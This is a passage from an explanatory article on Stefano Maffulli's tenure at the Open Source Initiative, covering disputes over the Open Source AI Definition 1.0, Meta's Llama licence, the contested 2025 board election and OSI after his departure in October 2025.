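The final text also seems to let developers withhold more data than OSI's argument can justify. An exception for data that nobody may share is defensible, and OSI said in its explanations that developers must share all the data they lawfully can. Version 1.0 requires them to describe all their data and list what is available elsewhere, but it does not clearly require them to release a dataset of their own. A company that paid for a dataset and owns every right in it could apparently keep it private, and its system could still qualify as open source.

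Some critics objected mainly to the haste. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy (2024) argued that there were too few systems to study in 2024, and that this biased OSI towards accepting whatever the first developers had done. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, complained that OSI's ten-person board had approved the definition without a vote of the members. OSI later conceded that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus and that some companies had not had time to take an official position, problems largely caused by the board's deadline.

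### Legislators and Meta

In his farewell post, Maffulli defended the hurry to define open-source AI, writing that without a definition from the community, policymakers might adopt someone else's or invent one. The European Union's AI Act treats some open-source models more leniently, so a company can benefit from calling its model open source. OSI's policy officer in Brussels, who had earlier worked for the EU on the Act's open-source exemption, wrote in a discussion of *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that lawmakers repeatedly asked what open-source AI was.

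His fear was reasonable, but version 1.0 came too late to prevent what he feared. The Act already described the relevant licence as one that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". A legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, found that OSI's definition follows this description quite closely, except on training data. Amanda Brock, who runs the British group OpenUK and once sat on OSI's board, doubted that legislators would want a definition that OSI planned to keep revising. She told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that a definition that "isn't fixed" is a risk. She would have defined components such as weights separately.

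Meta had the most to lose from the definition because it called Llama open source. Two of its employees had sat in the Llama 2 working group. When the definition appeared, a Meta spokesperson said there was "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not fit such complex models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). OSI agreed that the old definition needed adapting, but Llama's licence broke the basic rule that open-source licences may not restrict use. Gizmodo reported that it restricted using the model to improve other language models and prohibited various harmful uses. Meta also cited safety as its reason for not opening its training data, while critics told The Verge (2024) that it wanted to limit its legal liability and protect its competitive advantage. Safety is at best a partial explanation, because OSI asked for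 a description of the data, not the data themselves.

Maffulli said that Microsoft and Google had stopped using the term for models that were not fully open, but that talks with Meta had produced nothing. He compared Meta to Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, companies that invite others to build on a platform they control. He had made a similar criticism of Microsoft's document format in Italy. But Llama's licence already violated the original Open Source Definition, which supports Perens's argument that OSI did not need another. The new definition matters more for models like Mixtral, which OSI said would fail it even under an acceptable licence because Mistral did not disclose enough about the data.

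OSI cannot stop a company from using the term. A year after the release, Perens told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors had not accepted OSI as an authority. Brock said that a report sponsored by Meta had used its own made-up definition, much as Perens had predicted. She blamed OSI for raising the question, though Meta was already calling Llama open source before version 1.0 was released.

### AI's risks and responsible use

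In 2024, Maffulli stressed the risk of concentrated power above all others. He feared that society would be worse off if only "a handful of companies" had access to innovation in AI, and he expected misuse of the open-source label to make that more likely. Discussing the Deep Dive with TFiR, he had also called for guidelines and guardrails for the ethical use of AI systems. The podcast included episodes on curbing AI abuse and securing AI systems.

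None of this became a requirement in the definition. OSI treats responsible development and use as a separate matter, to be settled partly by government regulation, and refers readers to the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It says the definition does not prevent developers from following such principles. That is true of how they train or test a model, but a model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not meet the definition, however much its developer discloses. BLOOM and StarCoder failed OSI's tests because their licences restricted what people could use them for.

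The Open Source Initiative argues that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find problems. Its *What's Open Source AI?* says openness makes auditing easier, reduces bias and speeds up safety research. Published code and weights help researchers examine a model's behaviour. But if the developer withholds the training data, auditors cannot check whether its description of how it chose the data is accurate.

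## The 2025 board election, his departure and his position since

Opponents of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) took their case to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board election in early 2025. Affiliate organisations such as Debian vote on candidates for some seats, and dues-paying individual members vote on others. Both votes are advisory; the board makes the appointments and fills four of its twelve seats without any vote, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. OSI also told candidates in *OSI’s board of directors in 2025* that it expected every director to sign a board agreement before taking a seat.

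### The opposition candidates

Bradley Kuhn ran for an affiliate seat, and Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director, ran for an individual seat. They shared a platform of four proposals. The most important was to repeal the OSAID. Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, also wanted to run in opposition to the definition, but OSI rejected the nomination because it arrived about three hours late.

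The deadline was 11:59 pm Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 17 February, which is mid-afternoon in California, where Faraone lives and OSI has its address. FOSS Force reported that the nomination rules gave no time zone. Tracy Hinds, the board's chair, replied that everyone qualified to run had received it by email and that an extension would be unfair to the other candidates, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative*. Another candidate, Chad Whitacre, posted one of these emails in *luke missed the memo*. OSI had sent it on 14 February, and it gave the deadline in both UTC and Pacific time. If Faraone received it, OSI had given fair warning, though the page where candidates look up the rules should also give the deadline.

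OSI made a worse mistake over the number of seats. It advertised two individual seats and one affiliate seat when there were really one individual seat and two affiliate seats, and it corrected this only after nominations had closed. According to Kuhn (2025), in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections*, Debian would have nominated Faraone for an affiliate seat a week before the deadline, but it held back because Kuhn was already running for what looked like the only one. Kuhn admitted that the mistake helped him, since he now faced a small field for two seats. He blamed human error and did not think anyone had "rigged" the election, but he asked OSI to reopen nominations. OSI apologised and went ahead with the vote.

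### The board agreement and the count

Voting closed on Monday 17 March. That day OSI sent the candidates an email marked "TIME SENSITIVE", asking them to sign the board agreement within 47 hours. Nobody outside OSI yet knew the result. Kuhn (2025) writes in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that Hinds had confirmed at an orientation session that only the winners would need to sign. Fontana asked on OSI's forum why the request had come only after the vote.

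Maffulli answered that during the voting OSI had heard that some candidates might not intend to sign, and that it needed to know "who the actual candidates are" before counting the votes. He called this a matter of "process efficiency". Another forum user replied that OSI was changing the rules during the election in response to rumours about particular candidates.

Kuhn and Fontana had made their objection public in their platform. The agreement allowed directors to disagree during deliberations but required them afterwards to "support publicly all Board decisions", which Fontana called a "code of silence". The clause especially mattered to Kuhn and Fontana because, unless they won over a majority of the board, they would have had to publicly defend the definition they had campaigned to repeal. Both returned signed copies with the clause struck out.

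According to the minutes of its 20 March meeting, the Open Source Initiative's *2025-03-20* (2025), the board voted to follow the election results "after excluding the names" of candidates who had not signed in time. It reappointed Carlo Piana and added Ruth Suehle, president of the Apache Software Foundation, and McCoy Smith, a lawyer. The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) did not name the three excluded candidates but explained that two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. Hinds told Open Source Watch that Bentley Hensel was the one who returned it late. She said that Kuhn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible, and that the agreement had existed in its current form for five years.

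OSI removed the three candidates before it counted the ballots. Voters rank the candidates, and when one drops out, each of that candidate's votes passes to the voter's next choice. A ballot with Fontana first and Smith second therefore counted as a first choice for Smith. OSI reported 47 valid ballots from affiliates and 148 from individuals, but these totals do not show how many people had voted for the excluded candidates. The individual vote also had 11 empty ballots, some of which may have ranked only the removed candidates. Petitioners asked OSI for the full results (FOSS Force, 2025).

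The board had a fair case for refusing to seat anyone who would not sign the agreement, since it had announced that condition in advance, but a much weaker one for leaving votes for those candidates uncounted. It could have counted every ballot, published the result and declined to appoint a winner who rejected the agreement. Counting fewer than 210 ballots would have caused little delay, and it would have made public the members' advice, which was the purpose of the vote. Even if Kuhn and Fontana had both won, they would have held only two seats and could not have repealed the definition alone.

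OSI answered the criticism on 21 April. It acknowledged "limitations and corner cases" in its procedures and said that in future it would check eligibility before voting and ask candidates to sign an agreement when nominated. It also promised supporters better ways to give feedback, because elections were "a poor vehicle" for it. OSI did not say in the statement whether it would release a full count.

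### Maffulli's part in the election

As executive director, Maffulli ran the staff who organised the election, so he bore some responsibility for the confusion over deadlines and seats. But there is no evidence that he made either mistake himself. He attended the 20 March meeting as a guest without a vote and briefed the directors. By his own account, the board had asked candidates to sign early.

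He was, however, the one who defended the decision in public. When Kuhn accused OSI of tampering with the ballots, Maffulli replied that the agreement Kuhn and Fontana had signed "was not the one the board sent you", and said this was his last message on the topic. On LinkedIn he praised the new directors as the choice of "a strong community". FOSS Force's *OSI’s Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results* (2025) raised the question of whether members should demand resignations from the board "down to the executive director".

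The board showed no sign of wanting Maffulli to leave. On 18 April it approved his objectives for 2025 but insisted on a plan for version 2.0 of the OSAID and more varied sources of income, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2025). At the same meeting it named him one of three founders of OSI Europe, a Dutch foundation that would give OSI a better standing in European standards bodies. In May he presented a study by an outside firm, Proteus, which had interviewed people with a stake in the definition about what should follow version 1.0. The directors decided that they and Maffulli needed to examine it further before acting. In July he presented OSI's finances and operations as usual.

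### Leaving OSI

Deborah Bryant, OSI's former US policy director, accepted the board's invitation in August to work with the outgoing Maffulli and then stand in for him. On 15 September, the Open Source Initiative's *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search* (2025) announced that Maffulli would leave in October "to expand his work on Open Source AI and data governance". Three days later he gave his parting comments to the board in Brussels and showed it a prototype tool for reviewing licences. The directors then voted to thank him for his service, the OSAID and the "professionalization of the organisation", according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025-09-18* (2025).

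Maffulli's last day was probably 3 October, though OSI announced only the month. Bryant (2025), in *A Season of Change at OSI*, called Maffulli's final project the online conference Deep Dive: Data Governance, which the Open Source Initiative (2025) had scheduled for 1 to 3 October.

FOSS Force later gave a different explanation for his departure, writing that "some think" the handling of the election was ultimately behind it, but it named none of these people and cited no document. The timing gives the idea some support, since he left about six months after a dispute in which he had been OSI's public voice. The board also had no permanent successor ready, which suggests nobody had planned the change long in advance. But a hurried departure could have had many causes, and the board had approved his plans and given him a new role after the election.

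OSI's explanation is better supported. His work in his last months at OSI was largely on data governance and the future of the OSAID, and he said he wanted to continue with both. But the explanation is incomplete, because it does not cover why he had to leave the organisation that maintains the definition in order to work on it. He described his time there as "a four-year term", so he may have thought four years was enough.

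### The farewell essay

In his farewell essay, Maffulli recalled that when he arrived in 2021, some people thought OSI had nothing left to do because the Open Source Definition had "won". He wrote that OSI had since grown from a staff of one to a professional team, tripled its website visitors, increased its membership from hundreds to thousands, and worked with policymakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. He joked that it had also settled the spelling of "Open Source", with two capitals and no hyphen.

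The membership figure may include free members, who cannot vote. Anyone who wants to post on OSI's forum must join, and Kuhn had complained that OSI's annual reports confused free members with voting ones. Only 159 individuals cast ballots in March 2025, so most of the thousands of members had no vote or did not use it. The growth in staff is easier to confirm, because by 2025 OSI had people working on both American and European policy.

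Maffulli defended the OSAID as the product of "the broadest, most inclusive process possible given the urgency", and pointed to its public town halls and OSI's small budget. He also said it proved that the open-source community could "bridge competing interests" and agree on a shared vision for AI. This was too generous, because six months earlier two candidates had campaigned for repeal and OSI had declined to count their votes. He did accept that the definition "must continue to evolve".

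Most of his plans lay outside that community, which he called relatively small and made up of "dedicated believers". He wrote that governments and companies were already writing AI policies, and that everyone "from big tech to Melania Trump" was trying to make sense of the technology. He wanted to explain open source to people in charge who had never heard its arguments. OSI had made some progress on this before he left. At the September board meeting, its European policy analyst described a letter in which members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to call out companies that label their AI open source while restricting its use to keep out competitors.

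### His position since October 2025

The essay referred readers to maffulli.net for news of his "new endeavors". A biography on All Things Open describes him as most recently OSI's executive director and lists no later post. As of December 2026 there is no confirmed report of a new employer, client or appointment. The reference to his own website suggests he may be working independently, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether he kept any role in OSI Europe after helping to found it.

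### OSI and the definition after him

Bryant ran OSI for about six months, and money was her most urgent problem. The Open Source Initiative's *2025-10-17 Board Meeting* (2025) reported that large one-time grants had ended, as the board had expected. By January 2026 OSI had low reserves and was late in securing its next grant from the Sloan Foundation, which had helped fund work on the OSAID. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) called fundraising her "greatest focus".

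At that January meeting, Bryant also persuaded the board to cancel the spring election, with one director, Josh Berkus, opposed. Only one of the three staff members who used to run elections still worked at OSI, and Bryant did not want a new executive director to arrive while the board was also changing. In the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), she described the elections as "performatively democratic while being gameable" and said they represented only a small group. Before the 2025 vote, Kuhn had similarly written that OSI's elections gave members an illusion of power and that he would support ending them if OSI did not want to fix them.

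Readers disagreed about the decision in the comments under LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026). One thought it looked like an excuse to cancel the vote, since OSI had waited most of a year to begin a review. Another answered that a board of part-time volunteers should take its time. The board asked a working group to recommend by September 2026 a better way of choosing directors.

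Duane O'Brien, who had run open-source programmes at PayPal, Indeed and Capital One, took over as executive director on 13 April 2026 (Bryant, 2026, *Welcoming the New Executive Director!*). OSI had advertised for someone who could build consensus around "the next version" of the OSAID. FOSS Force expected the definition to shape his tenure but noted that he had not yet given his view of it.

OSI has kept promoting the definition. O’Brien (2026), in *From G7’s Vision on AI Openness to EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package*, reported that OSI had helped the G7 countries with a statement on openness in AI, the kind of audience Maffulli had hoped to reach. OSI and Duke University planned a meeting on open-source AI for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, where Maffulli had launched version 1.0 two years earlier. According to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open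 2026* (2026), the meeting was to help set a research agenda and advance the "practical implementation" of the OSAID. The announcement did not mention a new draft, and the website menu on the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) still listed version 1.0 on 2 December 2026.
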